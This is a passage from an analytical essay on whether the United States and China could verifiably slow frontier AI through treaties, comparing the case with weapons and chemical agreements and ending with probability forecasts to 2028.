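josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a guide for general readers on the forum LessWrong, combines such methods in a scenario that starts after a "warning shot", an incident alarming enough to make governments act. That order of events is plausible but awkward, because the equipment would take years to develop and the demand for it would come all at once. It is a good argument for funding the research now, as the July letter asked.

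### Where frontier AI differs from weapons

Armies decide how to use autonomous weapons, but private companies build frontier models. This makes binding rules easier in one respect, since a government can limit its companies without restricting itself. The Montreal Protocol worked in a similar way, through national controls on what the chemical industry produced. Governments can also bind companies at home while keeping international agreements non-binding. The EU already combines a binding law, the AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply. On balance, private development makes binding national law more likely and a treaty only slightly more likely.

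The United States has not taken that step federally. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to new models before release, and rules out any licensing requirement. The United States drafted the Political Declaration on military AI largely from rules it already had, and it would probably treat frontier AI the same way. A federal law along the lines Amodei proposes would therefore be the best early sign of an international agreement. There is public support for something like it. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", a way for leading companies to write rules that suit them.

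The small number of leading companies more clearly favors binding limits. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, so two governments could agree on rules for nine tenths of it, whereas no two governments control that share of the world's drones. But the two would find it hard to agree, because a freeze at current levels would keep an American advantage of five to one and an equal cap would erase it.

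By another measure the United States and China are close, because the best Chinese models trail the American ones by months. A real test of the capability prediction needs a measure chosen in advance, since otherwise someone could defend the prediction by picking whichever measure fitted the outcome. The lead in months is the better measure because it determines how long the United States could slow down alone.

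Leading states also share an interest in avoiding accidents. No government wants to lose control of its own AI systems or have them help a terrorist build a biological weapon. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the two rivals to negotiate. This shared interest makes agreement more likely, but a non-binding text is enough when each side would take precautions anyway. It would not be enough if each side believed that the first to build much stronger AI would gain a decisive advantage.

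Faster change weakens the case for treaties. The UN panel reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, it would grow 11-fold to 64-fold during a two-year negotiation. Thresholds would also become outdated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 32,000 chips in the example would take 4,000 two years later. Drafters could let a committee adjust the numbers, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do with their list of chemicals. But Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, doubt that most institutions, including governments, can keep up.

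The last difference is that a cap on training could not easily include a defense exemption like the one that helped the Council of Europe's convention along. A rule on use can exempt armies because it applies to particular uses, but the same model can write software for a bank or plan an air strike, and nobody has to decide which before training it. If the cap exempted military projects, either side could call its largest run a military project. If it did not, defense ministries would resist it for the same reasons they resist limits on autonomous weapons. The strict limits that are easiest to verify would therefore be the hardest to separate from the military competition that has kept the Geneva talks from producing a treaty.

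### How confident one can be

The four summit declarations came before anyone wrote these predictions down, and the same few governments shaped all four. Any match between the predictions and the declarations is therefore much weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

The prediction about consensus bodies deserves the most confidence, perhaps 95 percent through 2028, because it is so modest. The political prediction is right that small groups reach specific texts first, and a new US–Chinese text on AI risks by the end of 2028 is very likely. Its claim about changes of government needs qualifying, because New Delhi showed that even a hostile administration will sign a text that requires nothing of it. The capability prediction is plausible but depends on how one measures the lead. The verification prediction is the least certain, because states have never tried to limit chips or training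 by treaty, and the technology for checking compliance is unfinished. There is perhaps a one in twenty chance that both the United States and China will have accepted a binding limit on training by the end of 2028.

A serious accident could raise that figure, though perhaps by less than supporters of a treaty hope. After Chernobyl, states adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents within five months. A treaty on reactor safety took until 1994, and it leaves the standards largely to each country. If AI follows the same course, an accident would first turn the new incident channel into a legal duty to report. Limits on training would come later and be weaker.
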